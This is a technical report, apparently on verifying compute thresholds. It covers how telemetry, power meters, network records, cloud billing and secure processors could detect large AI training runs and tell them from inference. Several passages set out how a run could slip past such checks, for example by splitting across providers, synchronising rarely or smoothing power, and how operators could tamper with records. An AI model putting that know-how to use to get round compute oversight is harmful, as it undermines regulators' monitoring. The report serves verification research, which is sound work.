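The run would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations at any utilisation above 13%, well below what large runs normally achieve. It could not reach 10²⁶ even at full speed. The number of chips and the duration are therefore enough to place the run between the two thresholds, provided the verifier also knows the number format. Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double the peak speed and raise the upper limit to about 1.5 × 10²⁶.

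Meta's chips averaged 400 trillion operations per second each, which over the 54 days comes to 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth less than Meta's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵. Reaching that total at the same speed would take 67 days, so the 54 days probably don't cover the whole run.

Telemetry from one chip can provide most of the terms in the formula, but not the number of chips. At Meta's average speed, a single H100 performs about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations in 54 days, so a run of that length exceeds 10²⁵ operations only if at least 5,400 such chips contribute to it. Each chip's speed, power and duration are the same whether or not the run uses that many chips.

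Measuring a building's total power can help fill this gap. If the verifier knows how far one chip's power drops at each step, dividing the total swing by that amount gives the number of synchronized chips. A swing of 3.4 megawatts at 210 watts per chip indicates about 16,000 chips. But if the drop could be anywhere from 210 to 560 watts, the range between the 30% and 80% estimates, the same swing could come from as few as 6,100. The method also fails if equipment smooths the power before it reaches the meter.

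Several meters give a better count than one. The data centre that Ardestani and colleagues describe has five buildings, each with four halls, and each hall has three main switchboards. Each of the 60 switchboards supplies about 1,400 GPUs on average. A verifier with a meter on every switchboard could look for those whose power rises and falls together. If 45 of them did, the job would occupy roughly 62,000 chips. This estimate depends much less on the depth of the swings, because the verifier is counting the switchboards that share the pattern.

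According to Ardestani and colleagues, a GB200 at the chosen power limit has 2.4 times the performance of an H100. If each GB200 therefore averaged 2.4 × 400 = 960 trillion operations per second, such a job running on 62,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days.

Power draw is a poor guide to hidden work unless the number of chips and their speed are known. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, on A100s, a power recording might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity.

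Heim and colleagues point out that cloud companies keep billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware. These can also show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. However, a customer may run several jobs on the same group of rented machines, and Jiang and colleagues note that the provider generally does not know which machines belong to which job. To find out, it has to examine the connections between the machines.

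### The links between replicas

Suppose an operator has 16,384 chips and uses Meta's 128-chip arrangement for each copy of a 405-billion-weight model. The operator could use all 128 copies to train one model or to serve 128 separate groups of users. The connections inside each copy would be the same in both cases. The eight chips in each server would combine their partial results for each layer, and the 16 servers would pass intermediate results along the pipeline.

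The difference lies between the copies: training replicas exchange gradients at every step, while serving copies have none to exchange.

The layout can be pictured as a grid with 128 rows and 128 columns. Each row is one replica, and each column contains the chips that hold the same slice of the model in different replicas. Serving needs connections only along the rows, but training also needs them down the columns because the chips in a column have to sum their gradients for that slice. Together, the row and column connections link every chip to every other, directly or through other chips.

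| | One training run | Sixteen training runs | 128 serving replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of connected chips | 1 | 16 | 128 |
| Chips in each group | 16,384 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Sets of chips that share gradients | 128 sets of 128 chips | 2,048 sets of 8 chips | None |

A chip's traffic counter records how much data passes through, but not which chips the data moves between. Even a list of the chips it communicates with might not reveal the size of its group. In a common method for summing gradients, the chips form a ring, and each sends data to one neighbour and receives data from another, so a chip has two neighbours whether the ring contains eight chips or 128. The verifier would have to follow the connections from chip to chip to learn the ring's size.

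The 16,384 chips occupy 2,048 servers. If the verifier already knows which chips share a server, it needs evidence of at least 2,047 connections between servers to show that they all belong to one group. With fewer, some servers would have no demonstrated connection to the rest.

Records from many chips can also reveal the size of the model. In Meta's layout, one chip's gradients occupy about 12.7 gigabytes per step. At four bytes each, that is 3.2 billion weights, but that chip's records don't show how many other slices of the model exist. Adding up the gradients from all 128 chips in a replica gives about 1.6 terabytes, or 405 billion weights. The verifier would again have to know the number format, because the same traffic in two-byte numbers would imply a model twice as large.

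### Rebuilding jobs from network records

Jiang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud developed LLMPrism to reconstruct training jobs from network records alone. Huawei Cloud wanted such a tool because customers did not share the details of their jobs, which made it hard for engineers to find out why a job had slowed down. LLMPrism has run on one of the company's large training platforms since October 2024.

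The network switches send traffic records to a separate server. Each record gives the source, destination, starting time, duration and size of a transfer, along with the switches it passed through. LLMPrism starts by placing every chip in its own group and merges two groups whenever a chip in one exchanges data with a chip in the other. After a minute of records, each remaining group contains chips that communicate with each other, directly or through other chips.

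Network switch records miss traffic that stays inside a server. Suppose that each chip in Meta's layout exchanges data over the network only with chips in the same position in other servers. The records would then show eight separate groups of 2,048 chips, although all of them work on the same model. LLMPrism corrects for this with a map of which chips belong to which server. If two groups cover exactly the same servers, it treats them as one job, so the eight groups would merge into one job with 16,384 chips. For 128 serving replicas in the same arrangement, the same procedure would produce 128 jobs, each with 128 chips in 16 servers.

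LLMPrism then identifies the purpose of each connection. Transfers follow one another closely within a training step, and longer gaps separate the steps, so the software uses these gaps to find where each step begins and ends. It then counts the distinct transfer sizes between each pair of chips. Neighbouring pipeline stages send pieces of equal size, so a single size indicates pipeline traffic. Gradient exchanges are much larger and are sent in pieces of several sizes.

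Lost packets and missing records can obscure this difference, so LLMPrism adds a consistency check. If chip A shares gradients with chip B, and B with C, then A and C must hold the same slice of the model. LLMPrism therefore labels any connection between A and C as gradient traffic too. It then reconstructs a timeline for each chip, using the burst of gradient traffic to mark where each step ends.

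Jiang and colleagues tested each part of the method:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding the jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records | 19 jobs, confirmed with their users |
| Identifying the type of connection in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs, from one minute of records | 96% correct without the consistency check, 100% with it |
| Reconstructing the timeline of a 1,024-GPU job | Within 0.3% of the software's own records |

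These results show that a verifier can use network records to infer how many chips share a training job, how the job divides the model and how long each step takes, without access to the code or data. To estimate total operations, the verifier most needs the number of chips and the duration.

LLMPrism was tested only on training jobs, so the 100% figure does not measure how well it can tell training from inference. Some of its rules could fail on other work. Users' prompts vary in length, so a serving system might also send transfers of several sizes, which LLMPrism could misclassify as gradients. If an operator runs prefill and decode on separate chips, the prefill chips send their intermediate results to the decode chips, and those transfers could join many serving replicas into one large group.

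A verifier would therefore have to check how replicas exchange data, not just whether they are connected. Gradient exchanges should recur at every step, involve all replicas at about the same time, and move nearly equal amounts of data on each chip in a column. They should also coincide with the dips in power. Jiang and colleagues did not combine network and power data, so how much the combination would reduce false alarms is still unknown.

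LLMPrism may need further work to handle large mixture-of-experts models, because it distinguishes only pipeline and gradient traffic between servers, and expert shards also exchange tokens with chips in other servers. One minute of records may also be too short for a run with steps of 30 to 50 seconds, since it would contain only one or two gradient exchanges.

The verifier's position in the network affects what it can observe. In the Meta data centre that Ardestani and colleagues describe, one network connects the GPUs and another handles general traffic. Monitoring only the GPU network would exclude most of the traffic unrelated to communication between GPUs. The GPU network has three levels of switches, and above the lowest level it spreads each chip's data over many paths. A verifier monitoring one higher-level switch would see only some of the data, so it would do better to monitor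 the switches closest to the servers.

Other tools also monitor communication in large training jobs. *CCL-D* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing slow or stalled training and cites SkeletonHunter, a 2025 system that locates network failures in training jobs. Like LLMPrism, both systems are designed on the assumption that the job is training. A verifier would have to test such tools on clusters that also run large inference services before relying on them to distinguish training from inference.

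## When does cluster-level evidence mislead?

Telemetry from many chips can show whether they pause together (synchrony), how many do so (scale) and which ones exchange data (topology). Some services that do no training show at least two of these signs of training, and ordinary engineering can weaken each of them in a real training run.

### A cadence without learning

A regular cadence shows that chips follow a periodic schedule, but it does not show that a model's weights are changing. This is why each of the three detection rules in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* labelled each of five non-training workloads as training in at least 97% of recordings. One of these workloads was inference with requests arriving in regular waves. Two others were closer to training, as one ran the whole training step but discarded the update, and the other computed gradients without using them.

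Kimpson, Baker and Graham set each rule to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary inference. A "training" verdict has a likelihood ratio of nearly 100 when the alternative is ordinary inference, but only about 1 when the alternative is inference with periodic requests. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what else the building might be running.

Inference can look more periodic than training. *From Chips to Grids*, a 2026 energy-use study by the European think tank interface, reproduces power recordings from two individual GPUs. The training GPU stayed near 430 watts for hours, with a short dip about every 20,000 seconds. The inference GPU repeated a small rise and a sharp peak about every 25 seconds. A verifier who extended the search to training steps of 30 to 50 seconds, as in SK Telecom's run, would have to rule out inference cycles like this one.

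Hardware also produces cycles. On a single A100, Kimpson, Baker and Graham found a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz that came from the card's power controller and appeared whenever the load varied. They expect the controllers on separate cards to run out of step, so their swings would largely cancel in a large building. They suggest that a verifier keep a catalogue of each facility's known cycles, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their detectors.

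### Serving groups that move in step

Operators now serve large mixture-of-experts models on groups of chips as tightly connected as those in a training replica. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes DeepSeek-V3 decode groups that each span 144 chips across eighteen servers. *ISER-MoE* (2026) reports serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 40 to 56 chips of a 72-chip NVIDIA GB300 rack. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a production system that serves DeepSeek models across hundreds of Huawei chips.

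According to vLLM, an open-source serving project, the chips in such a group synchronise between expert layers because a token that starts on one chip may need an expert on any other. A chip with no requests runs dummy passes so that the others do not wait for it. A single long prompt can delay the whole group. A delay that appears on many chips at once may therefore show only that they share a serving group, not a training run.

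The speed of the cycle helps to tell decoding from training. Huawei's system takes at most 50 milliseconds per token, so a group makes at least 20 decode passes per second, or 10 if each pass yields two tokens, as in the *ISER-MoE* tests. Training steps usually take from about a second to tens of seconds. But a poorly chosen meter could hide this difference. If it takes 20 readings per second without first filtering out faster changes, a cycle of 19 passes per second looks like a 1-hertz cycle, which is in the middle of the range where the line tracker looks for training.

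Serving also differs from training in scale. An operator with 16,384 chips could run 113 decode groups of 144 chips each, and the groups would have no gradients to exchange. The synchrony and dense connections inside each group can mislead a verifier into suspecting training, but the groups' small size and the lack of links between them still point to serving. Chip-level readings help when decode is light enough to leave the arithmetic units mostly idle. They help less with a busy expert shard, which can look the same in training and serving.

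The size of a group will become a weaker clue as vendors connect more chips directly. NVIDIA plans to extend NVLink from 72 chips to 576 and later to 1,152. Any one of the sixteen 1,024-chip runs in the earlier example would fit inside a 1,152-chip system. Its gradient traffic would never reach the network switches, so a verifier who relied on switch records would miss it. A run on 16,384 chips would still have to send traffic between systems.

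### Prefill pools and bulk inference

Prefill is harder to rule out than decode because it keeps chips as busy as training does. Operators also have a commercial reason to run prefill on separate chips. When the same chips handle prefill and decode, every long prompt slows the answers that other users are already receiving, as vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) explains for a deployment on 24 chips. With separate chips, the length of incoming prompts doesn't affect the speed of answers.

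These pools can take up most of a serving system. The four *ISER-MoE* configurations divided their chips as follows:

| Simultaneous requests | Prefill chips | Decode chips | Share used for prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,626 | 40 | 16 | 71% |
| 1,152 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| 736 | 16 | 32 | 33% |
| 388 | 8 | 32 | 20% |

The largest used 71% of its chips for prefill even though the software reused about 95% of the stored intermediate results instead of recomputing them.

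Kimpson, Baker and Graham warn that a prefill pool under sustained load, or bulk inference such as a large model evaluation, could set off their detector. Both workloads repeat synchronised forward passes and data transfers, which may create a cycle like that of training. The researchers recorded neither workload, and their nearest test is the simulated inference with periodic requests, so this false alarm is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how often it would occur.

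Measuring the whole building's power gives some protection against mistaking prefill for training. Suppose 16,384 chips form 512 prefill groups of 32, and each chip's power drops by 210 watts between batches. If the groups work independently, their swings partly cancel, and the total typically swings by 16,384 × 210 ÷ √512 watts, or about 0.15 megawatts. In one training run on the same chips, the total would swing by 3.4 megawatts. The protection disappears if a central queue starts a batch on every group at the same moment, because the swings then add up as they do in training.

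When a large inference cluster runs prefill and decode on separate chips, its synchrony and scale could both mislead a verifier, who would then have to rely on topology. Prefill groups send intermediate results to decode chips, mostly in one direction, and don't need to exchange gradients with each other. Single-chip readings would help little, because some published classifiers label prefill as training and others don't.

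Scientific simulations can produce all three signs. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks and assigns them to different chips, which exchange values at the edges of their blocks after every time step and wait for the slowest chip. Ansari pointed out that power alone cannot distinguish such work from AI training. The pattern of connections differs somewhat, since chips in a simulation mostly exchange data with those handling neighbouring blocks, while training also sums gradients among chips that hold the same slice of a model. Chip-level readings are more useful here than with prefill, because many simulations rely on double-precision arithmetic, which language-model training rarely needs, and a counter for the double-precision units would reveal it.

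### Training that consists largely of inference

In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at tasks. One set of chips, the learner, adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely and sends the new weights to the chips that generate the next attempts.

These chips may run the same software as a commercial service. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) presents two open-source programs, SGLang and Miles, as one system that both serves DeepSeek-V4 and trains it by reinforcement learning.

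Inference's share of the operations depends on how much of the generated text the learner trains on. Generating a token takes about 2P operations and training on it takes 6P, so if the learner uses every token once, generation is a quarter of the total. If it uses only one token in four, generation takes 8P for every 6P of training, or 57% of the total.

Generation usually takes a larger share of chip time than of operations, because decode leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Suppose generating chips reach 10% of their peak speed and the learner's chips reach 40%. Generation takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. Even if the learner trains on every generated token, the two phases need chip time in the ratio 2 ÷ 0.1 to 6 ÷ 0.4, or 20 to 15, so generation would occupy 57% of the chip time.

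Synchrony and scale are both weaker evidence of training when some of the chips in a run only generate text. Those chips take no part in gradient sums, and their answers finish at different times. In the Miles run described earlier, a verifier who counted only the chips that share a training cadence would have found at most 32 of the 64, because the other 32 only generated text.

The two groups are still connected, and the traffic between them has an unusual pattern. For a model with 405 billion weights, the learner sends 810 gigabytes to each generating copy if it uses two bytes per weight. The generating copies send back much less data. A batch of 16 million tokens takes up about 0.13 gigabytes, at eight bytes for each token and its probability. An ordinary service also loads a full set of weights, but only when it starts or when the operator releases a new version. In reinforcement learning,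 the transfers recur throughout the run.

Chip-level readings are useful here if the verifier combines them with network records. A classifier can correctly label the generating chips "inference" but miss that they are part of a training run. If the network records show a group labelled "training" repeatedly sending model-sized transfers to groups labelled "inference", the verifier can count all of them as one run. Some developers instead use the same chips for generation and learning in turn. There are then no transfers between groups, but each chip's readings should alternate between the two phases.

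Reinforcement learning also needs ordinary processors to run the programs and simulated environments in which the model practises. NVIDIA says one of its new processor racks can run more than 22,500 such environments at once. It offers the same racks for commercial AI agents, so finding them in a data centre does not show that a model is being trained there.

### Runs that synchronise rarely

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, and its successors let groups of chips train separately for many steps instead of exchanging gradients after each step. The groups then share the changes in their weights, combine them and continue from the same new weights.

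Suppose the sixteen groups of 1,024 chips in the earlier example are training one model instead of sixteen, and combine their weights every 500 steps. At about 6 seconds per step, they exchange weights about every 50 minutes, so a verifier with one minute of network records would have only about a 2% chance of seeing an exchange. If the verifier missed it, the records would show sixteen separate groups, each apparently below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, although together they used 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train one model.

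The power evidence would mislead in the same way. Each group would keep its own timing and drift out of step with the others, so total power would swing by about 0.86 megawatts instead of 3.4.

The exchanges are rare but large. At four bytes per weight, the changes to a 405-billion-weight model take up 1.6 terabytes. Sending them out of each group at every 6-second step would require about 270 gigabytes per second, but sending them once every 50 minutes averages only 0.5 gigabytes per second, which an ordinary long-distance link can carry. A verifier who kept network records for a day would see nearly thirty of these transfers at regular intervals. Compression would make them smaller and harder to recognise.

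Synchrony can therefore still be detected inside each group, and topology can be detected over longer periods, but a quick estimate of scale can be far too low. Chip-level readings can show that all sixteen groups are training, but not that they are training the same model. These readings are still useful because the groups' combined operations give an upper limit on the size of any joint run. If that limit is above the threshold, the verifier has a reason to look for exchanges between the groups.

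A training run can also span several sites and still synchronise regularly, in which case a meter at one site would undercount the chips. Sites that train synchronously should share a cadence, including its irregular changes, so a verifier with a meter at each site could match them. interface reports that synchronous training works best when data centres are at most a few tens of kilometres apart, with an upper limit of around 100 kilometres. Farther apart, signals take too long, and very large runs begin to use partly asynchronous updates. Ansari notes that workload classification also becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training across several cloud providers.

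In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers how governments could respond if developers learned to train dangerous models across many small clusters. They could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitor smaller clusters, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. Barnett cautions that monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive, and that a capable operator might evade the internet providers' checks.

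A run with no common schedule is harder for power-based methods to detect. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated an asynchronous run with an unsteady cadence, their three decision rules detected it in 47% to 100% of recordings, depending on the rule. Developers have had reason to avoid this kind of training because it can reduce a model's accuracy, but Choukse and colleagues urge them to explore less synchronous methods to reduce strain on the electricity grid.

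### Smoothing power for the grid

Utilities limit how fast and how far a large customer's power demand may swing. Choukse and colleagues give an example of a limit on oscillations between 0.1 and 20 hertz, a range that includes most of the training cadences a verifier would look for. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites grid-connection requirements that cap the size of such oscillations. An operator may therefore have to remove the training cadence from a building's power draw before the building can connect to the grid.

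Operators can do this on the chip or between the chip and the meter, and the choice matters to a verifier:

| Method | Effect on the building's meter | Effect on the chip's power |
|---|---|---|
| Software that adds dummy calculations | Smaller swings | Smaller swings |
| A minimum power level set in the chip | Smaller swings | Smaller swings |
| Capacitors or batteries in the rack | Smaller swings | Swings remain |

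Ardestani and colleagues describe Meta software that constantly sends extra work to the chip's matrix units and backs off when it detects that it is slowing the training job. It can add nearly 800 watts per GB200 chip and reduces performance by less than 3%. They report that on a large training cluster it "completely mitigated" the pulses from training.

Choukse and colleagues examine a power floor built into the GB200. In a simulation based on a recording of real training, setting the floor at 90% of the chip's rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. The floor reduces swings in power draw but does not remove them. If each chip in a 16,384-chip run draws 700 watts while computing and 630 while waiting, the total still swings by about 1.1 megawatts. A verifier who assumed the usual 210-watt drop per chip would conclude that only about 5,500 chips were working together.

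Energy storage smooths the swings in a rack's power draw without wasting power on dummy work. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, first published in 2025, describes power supplies with 65 joules of storage per GPU. In a training test, these supplies largely eliminated the variation in the power entering the rack and cut its peak by 30%, but the swings inside the rack remained. NVIDIA lists 400 joules per GPU for its newer Vera Rubin racks.

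How much of a cadence this storage removes depends on how long the pauses last. If a GB200's power falls by 360 watts, or 30% of its 1,200-watt maximum, 65 joules of storage can cover a pause of about 0.18 seconds, and 400 joules can cover about 1.1 seconds. For an 80% drop, the figures are 0.07 and 0.42 seconds. In Meta's Llama 3 layout, the exchanges around each update would take at most about 0.4 seconds, so the newer racks could hide nearly all of that dip. A pause of several seconds would still show at the meter. Larger stores could hide even a pause that long, and *EasyRider* proposes a store that spreads sudden changes over thirty seconds or more.

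It is unclear which method of smoothing power will become standard. According to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, the smoothing built into some NVIDIA racks lasts one to two years, depending on use. The paper describes a software alternative. Choukse and colleagues, including NVIDIA engineers, considered the expected life of the GB200's power floor reasonable compared with a chip's typical five years, but wanted evidence from real use. They recommend combining methods on the chip with energy storage in the rack.

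A verifier has more options when the operator uses energy storage to smooth its power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggest placing a second meter between the store and the chips, where the power still swings. A meter on the store would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training swings to cancel them. If the store is inside the rack, these meters have to be there too.

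When dummy calculations smooth the power draw, a power sensor on the chip doesn't help, but other chip readings might. Meta's program works only on data already inside the processor and adds no traffic to the chip's memory, so memory activity could still follow the training step while power stays flat. No smoothing method changes which chips exchange gradients, or when, so network records still contain evidence of synchrony and scale that smoothing can remove from the power readings.

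### Are training and inference becoming the same thing?

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. NVIDIA sells the same 72-chip Vera Rubin rack for pretraining, later training and inference. interface describes training and inference as two ways of using the same chips, and reports that most large clusters run both, apart from a few dedicated to frontier training. Reinforcement learning already combines both in a single run.

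Inference can also make AI more capable. Barnett notes that reasoning models improve when they run for longer, and that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. Barnett thinks the sharp line between training and inference reflects how AI is built today and might blur in the future. A rule that limited only training could then miss much of the risk, even if every classifier worked perfectly.

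One reply is that a verifier can measure scale without knowing what the chips are doing, because their number, speed and time in use limit how many operations they can perform. Barnett acknowledges that if dangerous amounts of inference need a lot of computation, they may be possible only on large clusters that governments would already be monitoring.

But a rule based on scale alone would apply to more than training. At the average speed of Meta's chips, 16,384 H100s perform 10²⁵ operations in about 18 days. The same chips serving users at 10% of their peak speed would take about 71 days. A limit of 10²⁵ operations on all computation would soon cover many large commercial services, including those whose models never change.

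Such a limit could also miss small systems that matter. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, a government would have to watch even small clusters that could run it, which Barnett considers much harder than preventing its training. By that argument, the distinction remains useful as long as training a model requires far more chips working together than running it does.

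## Where must the classification logic run?

The classification logic, which turns telemetry into a verdict, has to run where the relevant readings come together, and which readings are relevant depends on the rule being enforced. If a rule bans all training on certain chips, software on each chip could in principle apply it. If a rule covers only training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the software needs records from every chip that might belong to the run, because a chip in one large run and a chip in one of sixteen small runs produce nearly the same readings. Petrie and Aarne (2025) make a similar point about hardware design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Each accelerator alone may seem to be doing standard matrix multiplication, so a guarantee about distributed work depends on knowing how data moves between accelerators.

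### What software at each level can decide

| Where the logic runs | Is a chip doing training work? | Is a run above a given size under way? | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | Often, though less reliably for part of a large model | No | All other chips |
| Server management controller | Often, for the four or eight chips in the server | No | Everything outside the server |
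| Network card or switch | Only weakly, from traffic | Only for the part of a run whose traffic passes it | Traffic inside servers and elsewhere in the network |
| Rack or facility meter | Not for individual chips | Partly, from the number of chips that pause together | Which chips exchange data, and what they compute |
| Cloud provider's control system | Yes, if it also receives chip readings | Yes, for runs in its own data centres | Other providers' chips and privately owned ones |
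| Verifier with data from several providers | Yes, if providers pass on chip readings | Yes, including runs that span providers | Chips that nobody reports |

Chip firmware probably has enough computing power to run a classifier. According to Petrie and Aarne, each NVIDIA GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores that manage the chip, some of which can access everything in it, including its memory. Firmware might be able to check directly whether the weights are changing. It would need the location of the weights in memory, since other contents change during inference too. This check would go beyond telemetry because it reads the operator's data, although the data could stay on the chip. Even if the check were always correct for one chip, it would not show how many others are training the same model.

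The server management controller is a small computer that monitors and manages a server's hardware. In some newer servers it sits on a plug-in module, which operators can replace without changing the motherboard. Petrie and Aarne note that it already reads the server's power use and might be able to read the chips' memory as well. However, its readings are easier to falsify because it sits off the main data path. Unlike chip firmware, it can compare all the chips in a server, but one server holds only 1/2,048 of the chips in a run like Meta's.

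A network card handles all the traffic between its chips and other servers, and some cards can also read chip memory. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that neither a server's main processor nor its network cards have information about the whole cluster. The processor has information about its own connections, and cards and switches have it only for the devices connected directly to them. Software that reconstructs a run has to combine records from many of these devices, as LLMPrism does on a separate server.

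Cluster management software already holds much of this information. O'Gara and colleagues name three NVIDIA tools that expose it at different layers, and consider such software the easiest choice when the operator cooperates. They doubt that a regulator could rely on it when the operator does not, because operators may be able to tamper with it easily and because data centres use different vendors' equipment and tools.

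### What a cloud provider could decide

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers classify workloads, since they already decide which customers get which chips. They expected frontier training in 2024 to have four distinguishing features:

- tens of thousands of accelerators
- fairly constant use of the accelerators' peak speed
- communication patterns that match the ways engineers divide a model
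- little traffic to and from outside networks such as the internet

Three of the four features describe a group of chips. Only the fourth, steady utilisation, can be fully measured from a single chip, and reinforcement learning has since made it less typical of training.

In their proposed process, the provider first lists the hardware configurations it offers that are large enough for frontier training. The list may be short because providers tend to specialise. The provider then collects labelled recordings of different workloads on each configuration and uses them to set thresholds or fit a classifier. When a customer asks for one of these configurations, the provider checks the customer's identity, asks what the hardware is for, compares the answer with the classification result, and investigates if the result is uncertain.

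This order makes classification errors easier to manage. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm leads to a report to the regulator. But if only 40 customers have clusters of the relevant size, a 5% false-positive rate means about two unnecessary investigations, far fewer than if the provider classified every chip separately.

The provider's most dependable records are also the most useful for estimating a run's size. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing data, which shows how many chips they used and for how long. Customers could change their power, traffic and utilisation readings by modifying their software, but this would probably reduce performance.

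Ansari rates this use of provider records as deployable today, along with workload classification when customers cooperate. The main gap is that one provider's records do not include privately owned chips or work a customer runs elsewhere. Heim and colleagues want the duties to apply also to companies that supply chips to their own AI teams. Such a company is both the operator and the provider, so an outside verifier still needs a reason to trust its records.

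A verifier who receives data from several providers can follow a run that moves between them. Suppose a developer trains a model the size of Llama 3 405B in five equal parts at five providers, each time on 16,384 H100s. Each part takes about 13 days and 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although the whole run is nearly four times that. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. Here the rate is five times what a developer would need to reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so each provider would have reason to ask questions even though its own total is below the threshold.

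The verifier can also rule out a prohibited run by elimination. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of what every known chip has been doing, which the verifier checks until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for such a run. This is demanding for a large fleet. At the average speed of Meta's chips, 100,000 H100s can perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, the verifier has to account for about 97% of the chips' time.

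### Three designs

**The chip decides alone.** This design reveals the least about the operator's work, since no readings have to leave the chip, and it keeps working when the network is down. For a rule about individual chips it might be enough. But if each chip stopped itself whenever its own classifier detected training, errors would accumulate quickly. Take a service that spreads a model over 144 chips, and apply the 3.06% false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a 30-second window would be

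1 − 0.9694¹⁴⁴ ≈ 99%,

and one stopped chip could hold up the whole group. If all 144 chips erred together, the chance would be only 3% per window, but that would still mean an interruption about every 16 minutes.

**Chips send signed summaries and a central point decides.** In the signing scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. It signs its measurements with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check which chip they came from. The summaries need to include the timing of each chip's activity and the chips it exchanged data with, because a chip's verdict alone leaves out the evidence that links it to other chips. The central point also needs a complete list of the chips in the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could otherwise report on only some of them.

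**Instruments outside the chips can be used to classify the workload.** Switches and power meters can cover many chips at once, from any manufacturer, without changes to the chips. Their records are good evidence of how many chips work together but weaker evidence of what those chips compute. The readings also have to be combined somewhere. In the Meta data centre with 60 switchboards, one switchboard's meter could not show how many of the others had the same cadence.

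For a rule about the size of a run, it is probably best to classify the run centrally, using both signed summaries and outside instruments. The summaries help separate training from inference, and the instruments provide a check on the number of chips.

### How much data would 100,000 chips send?

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reads nine counters once per second. If each reading takes four bytes, 100,000 chips produce

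100,000 × 9 × 4 bytes × 1 per second = 3.6 megabytes per second.

Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe took about 10 million samples per second. At two bytes per sample, the same number of chips would produce

100,000 × 10,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes per second.

Several other kinds of reading lie in between:

| Reading | One chip, per second | 100,000 chips, per second | 100,000 chips, per day |
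|---|---|---|---|
| Nine counters, once per second | 36 bytes | 3.6 megabytes | 0.3 terabytes |
| Power, 20 times per second | 80 bytes | 8 megabytes | 0.7 terabytes |
| Current, 400 times per second | 800 bytes | 80 megabytes | 7 terabytes |
| Log of each program the chip runs | 10 kilobytes | 1 gigabyte | 86 terabytes |
| Current, 39,000 times per second | 78 kilobytes | 7.8 gigabytes | 675 terabytes |
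| Current, 10 million times per second | 20 megabytes | 2 terabytes | 173,000 terabytes |

The figure for program logs is Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate. The line tracker used 20 power readings per second. The two slower current rates might be enough, judging by Gargiulo and Kulp's tests.

An operator can pool the slow readings without processing them first. Ninety days of counters from all 100,000 chips take up about 28 terabytes, which is modest for a data centre of that size. Summarising the readings locally would save little space, because Rahman and Tajdari's software turns each 30-second window, which takes 1,080 bytes raw, into 166 numbers that take 664 bytes at four bytes each. The summary would also discard most of the timing needed to compare chips centrally. Adding a 64-byte signature to each chip's readings every second would raise the total data rate to 10 megabytes per second,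 but signing once a minute would add only about 3%.

Current traces at 10 million samples per second need a processor near each sensor, mainly because storing and analysing 173,000 terabytes a day in one place is difficult. Sending the data is less of a problem, since 20 megabytes per second is a tiny fraction of what a chip's network port carries. A local processor could reduce a five-second trace of 100 megabytes to a few numbers, such as the start, length and depth of each dip in power. It would have to record the times by a clock shared with the other chips, because a drift of several seconds could make chips in the same run seem unrelated.

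Pooling telemetry reduces confidentiality. Heim and colleagues caution that some kinds of technical metadata could expose details of a customer's data. Timing and traffic records can also reveal how a developer divides a model across chips. A foreign government would learn a great deal from such records, while a provider that already holds them would learn little new.

### Secure processors that keep a shared count

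Under a proposal called FlexHEG, the chips themselves could classify the whole cluster's workload. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small secure processor, called the guarantee processor, that sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It monitors the data entering and leaving the chip and can exchange authenticated messages with the guarantee processors on other chips. One guarantee processor could also manage several chips in a shared enclosure.

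Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will exchange data, and each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its chip's partners. It can take them from a local table or request them from an outside authority, which may approve the list and set limits on bandwidth or time. The processor then encrypts outgoing data with a temporary key that it gives only to the approved partners. An authority that grants the approvals therefore knows the layout of the cluster before the first training step.

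To measure a run, Petrie and Aarne propose a count that travels with the data:

1. The operator restarts every chip to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor creates a new identifier for its chip and sets the chip's count of operations to zero.
2. As the chip works, the processor updates the count.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the processor attaches its whole log, which lists the count for each chip that has contributed so far.
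4. The processor that receives the data adds any new chips to its own log. For a chip that is already listed, it keeps the higher count.

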